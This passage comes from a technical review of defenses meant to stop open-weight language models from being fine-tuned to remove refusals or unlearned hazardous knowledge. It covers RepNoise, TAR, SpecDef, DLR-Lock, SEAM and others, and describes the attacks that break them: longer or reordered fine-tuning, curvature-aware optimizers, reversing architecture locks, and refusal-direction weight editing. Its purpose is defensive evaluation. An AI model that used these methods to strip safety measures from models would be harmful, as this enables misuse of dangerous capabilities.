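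This contradicts Rosati and colleagues, who tried both kinds of attack and reported that RepNoise could mitigate them. The difference may come from the training settings or the wording of the prompts. One of their own results also hints at the weakness. After they trained the RepNoise model on one of the harmless writing tasks, a harmful attack raised its harmfulness score to 0.27, compared with 0.08 without that training.

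For TAR, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on part of its own retain set, the text that TAR was designed not to forget. This recovered much of the biology score, whether they used their own code or that of TAR's designers. The result is a little harder to interpret than the one for RepNoise, because the retain set and the forget set both came from a collection of biology-related text, so the retain set might contain some material that helps with the test questions. However, TAR's designers had used that set because it was supposed to be safe to keep.

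Harmless training does not always undo TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their TAR biology model on economics texts, using much smaller steps than most of the attacks did. Its economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on WMDP, which measures dangerous knowledge, rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

Even so, recovery from harmless data is strong evidence against calling these methods removal. Qi and colleagues advise caution with words like "unlearning" for this reason. But "removal" is still a common description of the aim. The 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* places RepNoise among defenses that work by eliminating harmful representations.

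### A different prompt, and a damaged model

The first released version of TAR (TAR v1) kept a good deal of knowledge that the standard WMDP test did not detect, so an attacker did not always need to fine-tune it. The test gives the model a bare question and checks which of the letters A to D it assigns the highest probability as the next token. TAR v1 scored 24.0% on biology this way. Adding the marker that normally opens a text raised the score to 39.8%. Qi and colleagues also put the question in the model's usual chat format and let it write a full reply. When GPT-4o or human graders picked the answer out of the reply, the score was above 45%.

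The second version, TAR v2, no longer had this weakness, but it answered harmless biology questions badly. When asked "What is microbiology?", it produced a string of unrelated words and code fragments. Qi and colleagues asked each model 100 harmless biology questions and used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure how predictable the answers were. Their measure, perplexity, is higher for less natural text, and it was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for v1 and 16.4 for v2.

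Both versions had also lost abilities that have nothing to do with biology:

| Test | No defense | TAR v1 | TAR v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

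TAR was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so Qi and colleagues tried two prompt formats for each test and reported the better result. On GSM8K, v2 scored 4.8% with one format and 0.1% with the other.

Tamirisa and colleagues had mainly used MMLU to check that the model was still useful, and its score fell by only about ten points. A multiple-choice test can miss serious damage because the model only has to rank four letters, not write sentences. WMDP has the same limitation as a test of what knowledge a model has lost. The last row of the table shows that removing one kind of dangerous knowledge also weakened the model's ordinary refusals.

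Tamirisa and colleagues noted that when TAR kept hazardous knowledge low after an attack, the model also scored low on ordinary knowledge. So at least some of the failed attacks left a model that was bad at everything. They consider this acceptable, since it is the attacker's job to keep the model working. They also warned that honest users might ruin the model by fine-tuning it on data that accidentally contained some of the restricted material.

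### What the TAR team changed

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the prompt weakness in v1 to a mistake in their data. The retain set contained a lot of material from the area of biology the model was meant to forget, so training had been both removing and preserving that knowledge. They cleaned the data, retrained the model with the same method and released it as v2. Qi and colleagues used v2 for most of their TAR experiments at the designers' request, so the contamination doesn't explain the failures under repeated fine-tuning.

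They also confirmed that TAR's resistance to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning depended on the order of the examples, and found out why their own tests had not revealed this. A software library had replaced the random seeds they chose with a default one. As a result, the test attacks used only example orders that had already appeared in the simulated attacks during training, so the tests could not show whether TAR would resist other orders.

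After fixing this, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated one attack five times. The attacker's loss stayed high for the first 500 steps in every run, but after that the results varied. A 2025 revision of the paper therefore uses 500-step attacks. It reports an average post-attack score of 35.2% across 26 attacks on the biology model, each averaged over three runs. Some of these attacks begin with a short period of small updates, but none uses the gentler schedule that Qi and colleagues had used to break v2.

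The revised result is more believable but much weaker. The original paper assumed an attacker who could run 1,000 to 5,000 steps, and 500 is half the lower figure. As with attacks on images, nearly anyone who can run 500 steps can also run 1,000. A longer simulated attack during training might extend the protection, as the plateaus suggested, but the developer would need more compute.

Adding attacks to the training set helped in one case. An early version of TAR was vulnerable to attacks that fine-tuned on the retain set and the forget set in turn. When Tamirisa and colleagues added simulated versions of such attacks to training, the average biology score after these attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. They hoped the same approach would work for LoRA. It is less likely to help against attacks that use no gradients, such as those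 of Kuo and colleagues.

Neither method's designers claimed that it would stop every attacker. Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that adversaries can eventually get around tamper resistance, and that it is valuable because it raises their initial costs. Qi and colleagues agree that both defenses may do this in some cases, and think a limited claim can be useful if it is precise. Their example is a safe with a TL-15 rating, which can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Unlike a burglar, who has to worry about someone coming home, a person who has downloaded a model can take as long as they like.

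## Slowing fine-tuning by changing the curvature of the loss

TAR may have resisted some attacks only because the attacker's first training steps overshot and broke the model. Domenic Rosati's group, which had earlier developed RepNoise, set out to cause such overshooting deliberately. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* presents their defense, SpecDef, which makes ordinary fine-tuning diverge without changing the model's outputs.

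### Why high curvature forces small steps

Curvature is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. Gradient descent chooses each step from the slope at the current weights, so it goes wrong when the slope changes a lot over the length of the step. Take a single weight $\theta$ with loss $\lambda\theta^2/2$. The slope is $\lambda\theta$, the curvature is $\lambda$, and a step of size $\eta$ moves the weight to

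$$(1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta$$

If $\eta$ is $1/\lambda$, the weight lands on the minimum at 0. If $\eta$ is between $1/\lambda$ and $2/\lambda$, the weight overshoots but still ends up closer. Above $2/\lambda$, every step leaves it farther away. The loss $50\theta^2$, which illustrated TAR's instability, has a curvature of 100, so the limit on $\eta$ is 0.02. This is why an $\eta$ of 0.1 was too large and 0.005 was safe.

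The loss of a large model curves by a different amount in each direction, and the steepest direction limits the step for all of them. These curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is the steepest curvature anywhere in the region, standard theory guarantees that gradient descent will bring the size of the slope below a chosen $\epsilon$ within

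$$k = \left(\frac{\lambda_{\max}\, \|\theta_0 - \theta_*\|}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

steps, where $\theta_0$ is the released weights and $\theta_*$ the weights the attacker is heading for.

A defender could try to increase either the distance or the curvature. Rosati's group thinks increasing the distance is unlikely to work, because pretrained weights are already close to good weights for most tasks and methods designed to increase the distance have failed. Trapping the attacker in a bad local minimum is no better, since such minima are rare and hard to find, and noisy training can escape them. The group also rejects noisy gradients, citing the image defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke. The remaining option is curvature. The group calls defenses that change how fast training converges "convergence-rate control".

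The formula is a worst-case guarantee, though. Raising the curvature weakens the guarantee but doesn't prove that any particular attack will be slow, so the argument also depends on experiments.

### Two weights

The model from the first section that multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how curvature can rise while the output stays the same. Suppose the loss is $(ab-1)^2/2$, which is lowest when $ab = 1$. At any such point the Hessian is

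$$H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are 0 and $a^2 + b^2$. With $a = b = 1$, the top curvature is 2 and the largest stable step is 1. With $a = 1000$ and $b = 0.001$, the model gives the same output for every input, but the top curvature is about a million and the largest stable step is about $2 \times 10^{-6}$.

Suppose an attacker wants the product to be 1.1 and uses a learning rate of 0.01. Starting from $a = b = 1$, the first step takes the product to 1.002, and it then climbs smoothly toward 1.1. Starting from the lopsided weights, the slope with respect to $b$ is −100, so the first step moves $b$ from 0.001 to 1.001 and the product jumps to about 1,001. The next step takes the product to about −10 million.

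The attacker could switch to a step size of one millionth, which in this example would reach 1.1 almost exactly in a single step. So lopsided weights don't protect a model that has only one thing to learn, but a language model has to learn many things at once. Suppose we add a third weight $c$ with a separate loss of $(c-1)^2/2$, which has a curvature of 1. With a step size of one millionth, halving the error in $c$ takes about 700,000 steps. With $a = b = 1$, the attacker could use a step size of 0.5 and halve the error every step.

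This also explains why the first section's change from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) made fine-tuning faster. Near the minimum, each step corrects a fraction $\eta(a^2+b^2)$ of the error in the product. Raising the curvature speeds up training as long as that fraction stays below 1, and makes training diverge once it exceeds 2.

### How SpecDef inflates the curvature

Any weight matrix $W$ can be written as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ rotate and $\Sigma$ stretches along separate directions. The amounts of stretching are the singular values. SpecDef selects a few layers and multiplies their largest singular values by a factor $\alpha$, which ranged from a thousand to a billion in most of the language-model tests. It then adds a layer that shrinks the same directions by the same factor:

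$$W = \left(U\,\Sigma\,\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top\right)\left(U\,\tilde\Sigma\,V^\top\right)$$

Here $\tilde\Sigma$ contains the enlarged singular values. If a layer stretches one direction by 3 and $\alpha$ is 10,000, the altered layer stretches it by 30,000 and the new layer divides by 10,000. The two layers correspond to $a$ and $b$. The compensation usually needs its own layer because most language models apply a nonlinear function between existing layers, which would alter the enlarged values.

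A theorem connects the singular values to the curvature:

$$\lambda_{\max} \ge \sigma(A)\,\sigma_1(B)\,\sigma(C)\,\cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2$$

$B$ is the altered matrix, and $\sigma_1(B)$ is its largest singular value. $A$ and $C$ are the parts of the Hessian that depend on the data and the other layers, and $\sigma(A)$ and $\sigma(C)$ are singular values of those parts. The cosines measure how well the three matrices line up. Making $\sigma_1(B)$ a thousand times larger raises this minimum a thousandfold, but the minimum is close to zero if the matrices line up badly. In small test networks, raising one singular value from 1 to 5,000 raised the top curvature from about 1.5 to about 3,500.

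SpecDef needs no training. Altering ten layers of the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model took less than 15 seconds, and the Llama model's scores on standard tests changed by at most one point, even with $\alpha$ set to a billion. Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues introduced the method in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* as a global lock on training, and the newer version likewise blocks both harmful and harmless fine-tuning.

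### Earlier defenses at different learning rates

Rosati's group compared SpecDef with ten earlier defenses, using the models that other teams had released. The attack fine-tuned each model on WMDP biology questions, and the score came from questions held back from training. The group ran it at five learning rates and counted the steps until the score passed 60%, up to a maximum of 510. These are some of the results for Llama models with 8 billion parameters:

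| Defense | Score before attack | Steps at lowest learning rate | Steps at highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 20 |
| Circuit breakers, used for unlearning | 25.1% | 300 | 23 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Not reached (55.8%) | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | Not reached (46.8%) | 33 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | Not reached (44.4%) | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached (30.7%) | 66 |
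| SpecDef, $\alpha$ = 10,000 | 20.4% | Model broke by step 10 | Model broke by step 10 |

The figures in parentheses are the final scores. ELM, RMU and GradDiff are unlearning methods, and the SpecDef model had first gone through ELM.

TAR looked almost perfect at the lowest learning rate but lasted 66 steps at the highest. All the earlier defenses failed at some learning rate, and the slowest to fail, a model pretrained on filtered data, took 126 steps. Some of them took longer than the undefended model, but that model started from 48% and had less to relearn. Either way, the delay at the highest rate was tens of steps.

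The group also found that the earlier defenses had not raised the curvature, since their singular values were about the same as the original model's. In the runs that resisted attack, the gradients of RepNoise, GradDiff and an unlearning method called NPO became very small and the loss stopped changing. This suggests that the loss on harmful data had become unusually flat in some directions, which would slow an attacker using small steps.

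If so, a moderate increase in curvature should help the attacker. RepNoise had reached only 46% after 510 steps, but with slightly higher curvature it passed 60% in about 26 steps, and RMU did so in 23. TAR was an exception, as its average score rose only to 51% and at least one run broke the model. AdaHessian, an optimizer designed to allow for curvature, worked well against most of the other defenses but also broke the TAR model in every run. Both results fit Qi and colleagues' suspicion that TAR relies on unstable training. Averaging over more examples did little to weaken most of these defenses, which suggests that most don't rely on random noise in the gradients, as some of the 2018 image defenses did.

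### What happened when attackers trained a SpecDef model

With the multiplier $\alpha$ at 10,000, relearning runs on the unlearned Llama model diverged at all five learning rates. Some attacks that trained Llama to answer harmful questions still succeeded at 10,000, and it took an $\alpha$ of one million to make all of them diverge. LoRA attacks on gpt-oss failed at 10,000, but some succeeded at 1,000.

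Smaller multipliers can make a model easier to attack, as the two-weight example predicts. At the lowest learning rate, a RepNoise model still gave harmful answers only about 10% of the time after 2,597 steps. With SpecDef added at a multiplier of 1,000, the rate passed 60% in about 40 steps, and none of the runs broke the model.

In a test on an image generator, smaller fine-tuning steps overcame SpecDef until its multiplier was raised. The generator's developers had removed Van Gogh's style, but fine-tuning restored it within ten passes through the training pictures. SpecDef with a multiplier of 10,000 prevented this. But when the attacker used steps a hundred times smaller, the style returned about as fully as it had without the defense. Blocking those steps required a multiplier of a million.

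An attacker can't shrink the steps forever, because below some size the updates have no practical effect. So the defender can measure the smallest learning rate at which the model still learns and use its reciprocal as a starting point for $\alpha$. If that rate is one millionth, $\alpha$ should be about a million.

The stopping rule may slightly favor SpecDef. A run ended, and counted as a success for the defense, as soon as the model's perplexity on ordinary text doubled, even if the model would have recovered with more training. This probably makes little difference at high multipliers, where biology scores were around or below chance within ten steps. It could matter at lower multipliers, where only some runs broke down.

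### Optimizers that allow for curvature

An optimizer that estimates the curvature can take short steps in steep directions and longer ones in flat directions. This makes it a plausible adaptive attack on SpecDef, so Rosati's group tested three such optimizers. Sophia diverged in every run at a multiplier of 1,000, and AdaHessian did at 10,000. At 1,000, Muon reached the target faster than on the unaltered model, averaging 140 steps instead of 316 at its highest learning rate, but it diverged in every run at 100,000.

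A curvature estimate helps only if the curvature stays about the same throughout the step. In the two-weight example, the curvature along $b$ is $a^2$. At $a = 1000$, it changes by about 2,000 for each unit that $a$ moves, so an estimate soon becomes inaccurate. SpecDef often raises this rate of change along with the curvature, and the rate of change limits even methods that compute the Hessian exactly.

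Sophia and AdaHessian were much more effective against most of the earlier defenses, though Muon was not. For example, Sophia brought the RepNoise model past 60% in 30 to 40 steps at all three learning rates tried.

### The price of undoing it

None of these attacks was designed specifically for SpecDef. The paper proves that an attacker who knows how the defense works can reduce the defended model's largest singular value from $M$ to $M^{1/k}$, without changing the outputs, by making the model about $k$ times as large. If $M$ is a million, doubling the model's size reduces the largest singular value to 1,000, and tripling the size reduces it to 100. A bigger multiplier helps the defender little, since raising $M$ from a million to a trillion only doubles the model size the attacker needs to reach the same value.

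A companion theorem extends this beyond SpecDef. It assumes that inputs are bounded and that the functions between layers never become very steep, which is roughly true of most networks. Only the weight matrices can then raise the curvature without limit, so any defense that relies on high curvature is open to the same attack.

Rosati's group tested SpecDef on a language model with 360 million parameters. Without the defense, ten steps of fine-tuning were enough to remove the model's refusals. Applying SpecDef to all its layers more than doubled the model's size. Undoing the defense then required about 4 times as many parameters for a multiplier of 100,000, 6 times for a million and 10 times for ten million. At ten million, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

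That would still fit on a gaming graphics card. The same tenfold increase would turn an 8-billion-parameter model into one with at least 80 billion, which is an obstacle for someone working at home but not for a well-funded group.

The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the resources an attacker needs. It shows that a larger model is enough to undo the defense, but another method may require less. SpecDef does not hide the layers it changes, and its designers concede that an attacker could reverse the change directly. A developer can't treat the fourfold or tenfold increase as the minimum an attacker needs, for the same reason that a failed attack on an image classifier does not establish how robust the classifier is.

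### Preventing accidents and stopping attackers

SpecDef is masking in the sense used for image classifiers. It doesn't change the model's output for any input, so all the harmful knowledge is still there and prompts that worked before will still work. The defense affects only the search for weights that express that knowledge. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues more generally that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test of open-weight safeguards, since manipulating prompts or internal representations is much easier than fine-tuning.

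Unlike the designers of most of the broken image defenses, SpecDef's designers say this themselves and quantify how much it takes to get around their defense. Rosati's group distinguishes "safety", where nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard, from "security", where somebody is, and recommends SpecDef only for safety. Users sometimes weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it on harmless data, which can't happen if the model can't be trained. For security, the group expects convergence-rate control to deter only attackers with little skill or computing power.

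SpecDef has a drawback even as protection against accidents. The people who might remove a safeguard by accident are those who want to fine-tune the model, and SpecDef stops them from fine-tuning it at all. If they undo SpecDef to do their work, fine-tuning can remove the refusals as easily as before. The group hopes later versions can slow training on some kinds of data and not others.

### Making the backward pass expensive

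*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple, 2026) tries to make fine-tuning harder by changing the model's architecture. It assumes an attacker who has the weights and knows exactly how the defense works, but can't afford to pretrain a comparable model or train a copy on the locked model's outputs. Rosati's group also excludes attackers who could do either, but its main tests of SpecDef use attackers who don't exploit knowledge of the defense.

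The aim is to multiply the attacker's cost by some factor $\kappa$:

$$C(g \to p) \ge \kappa\, C(f \to p)$$

$C(f \to p)$ is the smallest number of GPU-hours that any available method needs to bring the original model $f$ to performance $p$ on some task, including the hours spent searching for good training settings. The locked model is $g$.

By this standard, Sakamoto and colleagues dismiss locks that rescale weights, because an informed attacker can detect and reverse them with negligible effort. They also doubt that a defender can train a model into a state that resists training, since the defender would have to find that state with the same kind of search the state is supposed to defeat. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, they tried to make a network's loss much steeper without changing its outputs. None of their runs succeeded, although simple rescaling shows that such networks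 exist. The result is only suggestive, because they tested a two-layer network and used steepness and distance as stand-ins for how hard a model is to fine-tune.

Their own method, DLR-Lock, exploits the fact that training needs more memory than use. A language model contains blocks called MLPs that process each token separately. DLR-Lock replaces each of these wide, shallow blocks with a long chain of thin layers and trains the chain to give the same output:

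$$h_{i+1} = h_i + c_i\, B_i\, \phi\left(A_i\, \mathrm{norm}(h_i)\right)$$

In a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, the chain has 141 layers. In each layer, $A_i$ compresses 1,024 numbers to 32, $\phi$ is a nonlinear function, $B_i$ expands the result back to 1,024, and $c_i$ is a learned scale. Someone using the model can discard each $h_i$ after computing the next layer, but training it requires storing or recomputing all 141 for the backward pass, even if the chain's own weights are frozen.

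Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned the original and locked versions of this model on Wikipedia text. The original matched the locked version's best result with 4.8 times fewer tokens. Allowing for recomputed activations, fine-tuning the locked version took at least 6.4 times as much arithmetic. It took 109 times as many GPU-hours as measured, but that figure includes slow code that a determined attacker could partly replace. The locked version did not match the original's best result at any of the four learning rates tried.

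That last result may not come from the long chain, because in a later test a replacement with only one layer leveled off at the same loss as one with 142. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the plateau to the mismatch between the new blocks and the old ones. It could also be a problem that better training would fix, as happened with TAR. The extra memory and time per step are more dependable, because they follow from how gradients are computed.

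When fine-tuned on a dataset of harmful questions and answers, locked models took 17 to 39 times as long to reach their lowest loss. However, these models were only pretrained, so they had no refusals to remove, and nobody checked whether their answers became harmful.

DLR-Lock can also reduce the quality of the developer's model. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, it lowered the MMLU score from 73.0% to 58.1%, a bigger drop than TAR's. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the drop to a limited training budget and a mismatch between their data and Qwen's. MMLU scores barely changed on models they had pretrained themselves, but those scores were already near chance.

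An attacker can also reverse the procedure by training ordinary MLPs to imitate the chains. For the small Qwen model, this took slightly more computation than locking the model did, and about 50 times as much as one fine-tuning run. The attacker in that test had the same training data as the defender, and other data worked less well.

*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) instead proposes concentrating pretraining in a small subset of the weights and keeping that subset secret when the model is released. People who know the subset can fine-tune normally, while others destabilize the model by updating all the weights. Sakamoto and colleagues object that statistics such as the size of the weights might reveal the subset, and that the reported benchmark scores are too close to chance to show whether the model kept its quality.

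DLR-Lock has no secret for an attacker to find, but a model has to be unlocked only once. Whoever unlocks it can publish the unlocked model, and everyone who downloads that copy can fine-tune it at the usual speed.

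## Fifteen fine-tuning defenses and the effect of longer training

Anyone who has downloaded a model can train it for as long as they like, but designers usually test fine-tuning defenses against a fixed amount of training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen of these defenses, including RepNoise and TAR, and tested six of them against longer training. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful after the training than at release. Kuo, Smith and Yadav got past some of the fifteen defenses without any training.

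### Making harmful training ineffective

Twelve of the fifteen defenses are designed to keep harmful training from making much progress from the released weights, a strategy Zloczower and colleagues call anchoring. The other three are designed to make harmful training wreck the model. The survey reduces the fifteen training losses to four templates.

The first template trains the model to withstand a limited disturbance. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, had noticed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts the activations a model produces on its safety-training examples. The shift grew with the share of harmful data, and they suspected that it was what broke the refusals. Vaccine therefore disturbs the activations on purpose during safety training:

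$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho}\ L(\theta, \epsilon)$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the safety examples when $\epsilon$ is added to the activations, and $\rho$ limits the size of $\epsilon$. This is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, applied to activations instead of pixels. But Vaccine estimates the worst disturbance from a single gradient $g$:

$$\epsilon^* = \rho\, \frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

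With two activations, a gradient of (3, 4) and a $\rho$ of 1, the disturbance is (0.6, 0.8). Huang and colleagues note the similarity to the fast gradient sign method, the single-step attack on images. Image networks trained only on large single-step attacks had no robustness against multi-step attacks. Even if Vaccine avoids that problem, it trains only for disturbances up to $\rho$, and further fine-tuning can shift the activations by more than that.

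Huang and colleagues designed Vaccine for companies that fine-tune models on data uploaded by their users, some of it harmful. It was a reasonable design for that setting, where the company decides how long the training runs, and it lowered the harmfulness score by up to 9.8%. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't control how long others fine-tune it.

The second template removes useful structure from the activations on harmful text. In outline, the loss is

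$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D\left(z_\theta(x_h),\ \text{noise}\right)$$

where $L_{\text{align}}$ keeps the model safe and useful, $z_\theta(x_h)$ is the activations on a harmful text, and $D$ measures how far they are from random noise. RepNoise is the main example. Its constraint applies only at the released weights.

In the third template, the developer simulates an attack during training and penalizes its success. If $\theta'$ is the weights after the simulated attack, the loss is

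$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R(\theta, \theta')$$

where $R$ is high when the attack has worked. TAR simulates dozens of steps, but Booster, a cheaper method, simulates only one. Let $L_h$ be the loss on harmful answers, $g$ its gradient and $\alpha$ the length of the step. Booster penalizes the amount by which the step lowers $L_h$:

$$R = L_h(\theta) - L_h\left(\theta - \alpha \frac{g}{\|g\|}\right) \approx \alpha\, \|g\|$$

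The approximation holds because a short step straight downhill lowers the loss by the length of the step times the slope. Zloczower and colleagues point out that Booster is therefore roughly a penalty on the size of the harmful gradient. Defensive distillation failed in an uncomfortably similar way, since its tiny gradients stopped the attacks but the errors remained. A loss can be nearly flat at the released weights and fall steeply a little farther away. An attacker would then make slow progress at first and normal progress later.

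### Making harmful training wreck the model

The fourth template ties harmful training to a loss of general ability. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, do this in their defense, SEAM, by comparing two gradients:

$$L_{\text{sd}}(\theta) = \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

Here $g_a$ is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ is the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. Training pushes the cosine toward −1, where the two gradients point in opposite directions and any step that lowers the loss on harmful examples raises the loss on ordinary ones.

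Suppose a model has two weights, with $g_a = (1, 0)$ and $g_b = (-0.6, 0.8)$. The cosine between them is −0.6, so a small step along the harmful slope that lowers the harmful loss by 0.01 raises the ordinary loss by 0.006. SEAM also raises the harmful loss in advance, so that the attacker has to lower it further and does more damage in the process. A third term trains the model to refuse.

The other two self-destructive defenses in the survey are CTRAP and SDD. CTRAP simulates one harmful fine-tuning step and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token, so it uses the third template for a different purpose. SDD trains the model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests, in the hope that undoing this training will damage its general ability to follow instructions.

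Wang and colleagues tested SEAM more thoroughly than RepNoise and TAR were first tested. They attacked a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model at five learning rates and repeated each attack twenty times. The undefended model kept its general abilities, and its average harmfulness score rose from 5% to between 47% and 80%. With SEAM, the average never exceeded 5.5%. The defended model's score on general tests fell from about 51% to 48% at the lowest learning rate and to about 26%, close to guessing, at the two highest.

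They counted an attack as a success only if harmfulness exceeded 10% while the general score stayed above 30%. None of their main attacks on Llama 2 met both conditions, but some of their other experiments did. A newer 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 17.5% harmfulness with a general score of 40.4%, and an 8-billion-parameter one reached 12.6% with 35.5%. Both harmfulness scores are still far below the 77% to 78% that the undefended versions reached.

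The main attacks on SEAM ran for 250 steps. Wang and colleagues also tried much smaller updates over as many as 50,000 steps. Some intermediate runs nearly succeeded, with harmfulness of 9.7% and 9.9% and general scores around 40%, but the longest runs destroyed the model. This is some evidence that SEAM withstands longer training, but it comes from SEAM's designers, who tested one model.

A destroyed model was also hard to repair. Further training on 10,000 examples raised its general score only from 24.5% to 25.8%. Wang and colleagues see this as a deterrent, but an attacker who ruins one copy can go back to the original download and try different settings.

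### An attacker who also wants a useful model

Self-destruction works best against an attacker who minimizes only the harmful loss. In the two-weight example, the two gradients sum to (0.4, 0.8), and a small step against that sum lowers both losses. A direction that lowers both exists as long as the gradients are not exactly opposed, and an attacker who also tries to keep the model useful will tend to find it.

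Wang and colleagues tried an attack of this kind. As they gave more weight to ordinary data, SEAM's harmfulness score rose from 3.1% to 9.4%, while its general score stayed at about 43% to 45%. Harmfulness was highest at the largest weight they tried, so testing larger weights would have been useful. The 2019 checklist for image defenses includes the same advice for attacks that haven't yet leveled off.

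In an earlier version of their paper, Zloczower and colleagues made such an attack their main test. They ran it on sixteen models defended with Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD or an unlearning method. The share of harmful answers rose by 20 to 74 percentage points. General ability barely changed, except in the unlearning model, where it improved greatly. The results were averages over three runs, and some were less reliable than others. For VAA on one Qwen model, the average rise was 24 points with a standard deviation of 28.

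That version concluded that the defenses fail because their designers assume the attacker cares only about harm. It also said that a single family of attacks covers RepNoise, TAR and SEAM, but none of the three was tested. A second attack used only the harmful loss, with a different step-size schedule, and broke SDD about as thoroughly, which weakened the explanation a little.

### Three passes through the same data

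The current version, from October 2026, drops the ordinary data and simply trains for longer. It uses four open-weight models, three learning rates and these six defenses:

| Defense | Strategy | What its training does |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Anchoring | Disturbs the activations on safety examples |
| VAA | Anchoring | Disturbs the weights and gives more attention to easily forgotten safety examples |
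| SAM-unlearning | Anchoring | Seeks a flat region of the loss around an unlearned model |
| Booster | Anchoring | Penalizes progress in one simulated harmful step |
| CTRAP | Self-destruction | Makes the model collapse after one simulated harmful step |
| SDD | Self-destruction | Pairs harmful requests with irrelevant answers |

Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 steps. Zloczower and colleagues saved the model at 21 points along the way and gave it 1,000 harmful requests from a separate test set. An automated judge graded each answer from 0 to 1. They also tracked general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

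The harmfulness score rose in every defended run, by 0.372 on average. A defense can allow some rise and still keep harmfulness well below the undefended level, so the defended models also need to be compared with undefended ones. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defenses made practically no difference after three passes. The defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

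VAA did much better on Zephyr, a model derived from Mistral. Harmfulness stayed low, but general ability fell. The judge gives higher scores to specific, convincing answers, so a less capable model may score lower partly because it writes worse answers. In some other runs, harmfulness returned only as the model lost general ability. This is a partial success for the defense, because an attacker who wants competent help gains little from a model that complies but is less capable.

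Every run used the same random seed and the same source of harmful examples. The seed matters because changing the order of the examples was enough to break RepNoise and TAR. A different order might have changed individual results here too, but it is very unlikely to have reversed all 72. The attacks also used only LoRA, not full fine-tuning, which is a bigger limitation. Zloczower and colleagues trained the defended models themselves, and they adapted the unlearning method, originally meant for hazardous biology, to preserve refusals. None of the six defenses uses the second template, so the experiment doesn't add to what Qi and colleagues found about RepNoise.

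The curves don't reliably show how long each defense lasts. The step size followed a schedule planned for all 3,375 steps, so a model saved after 300 steps does not show what an attack designed for 300 steps could achieve. An attack with a shorter schedule might succeed in fewer steps.

### Strong against weak attacks

Hossain and colleagues rebuilt several of the same defenses for TamperBench, and their results suggest that the defenses work against the weak attackers their designers had in mind. When an attack was limited to 64 steps and only 2% of its data was harmful, a tuned version of Booster cut the harmfulness score on a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, but on a Llama base model it cut the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against a full-strength attack, every version of Booster and TAR in this comparison had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82 on all three models tested.

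SDD and the default version of Booster also made little difference on two of the models, where the average scores for harmful attacks were within 0.04 of the undefended ones. A variant of Vaccine damaged two Llama models so badly that their scores on a general knowledge test fell from between 0.38 and 0.46 to less than 0.10, and attackers could still make those models harmful.

This gap between designers' tests and outside tests is common. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that designers often report that their defenses resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defenses resist several hundred.

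A newer defense called PATCHER trains against stronger simulated attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that PATCHER's lead over other methods stays about the same as the attacker trains for longer. That is encouraging, but all of the defenses, including PATCHER, could still be getting steadily worse. The paper also tests attackers who know about PATCHER and vary the data, the training settings and the loss. It suggests adding simulated attackers with other learning rates and optimizers.

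### Attacks that need no training

Kuo and colleagues attacked TAR and SEAM by editing the refusal direction out of the weights or supplying the opening words of an answer. Success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defense and the test. On HarmBench requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, weight editing alone succeeded 93% of the time against SEAM and 77% against TAR.

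Choosing one attack variant at random for each request, instead of taking the best of 96, gave success rates of 5% against SEAM and 30% against TAR. With twenty random variants, the rates were 56% and 66%. A real attacker would not pick at random, since many of the variants edit layers where changes have little effect. But no single edited model answered 93% of the requests in this test, so it is easy to overstate SEAM's weakness.

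The edit does little harm to the model, and less than the defenses had already done. Applying one preselected edit to all requests changed the undefended Llama model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 67.0%, SEAM's from 63.0% to 61.5%, and TAR's from 47.4% to 48.4%.

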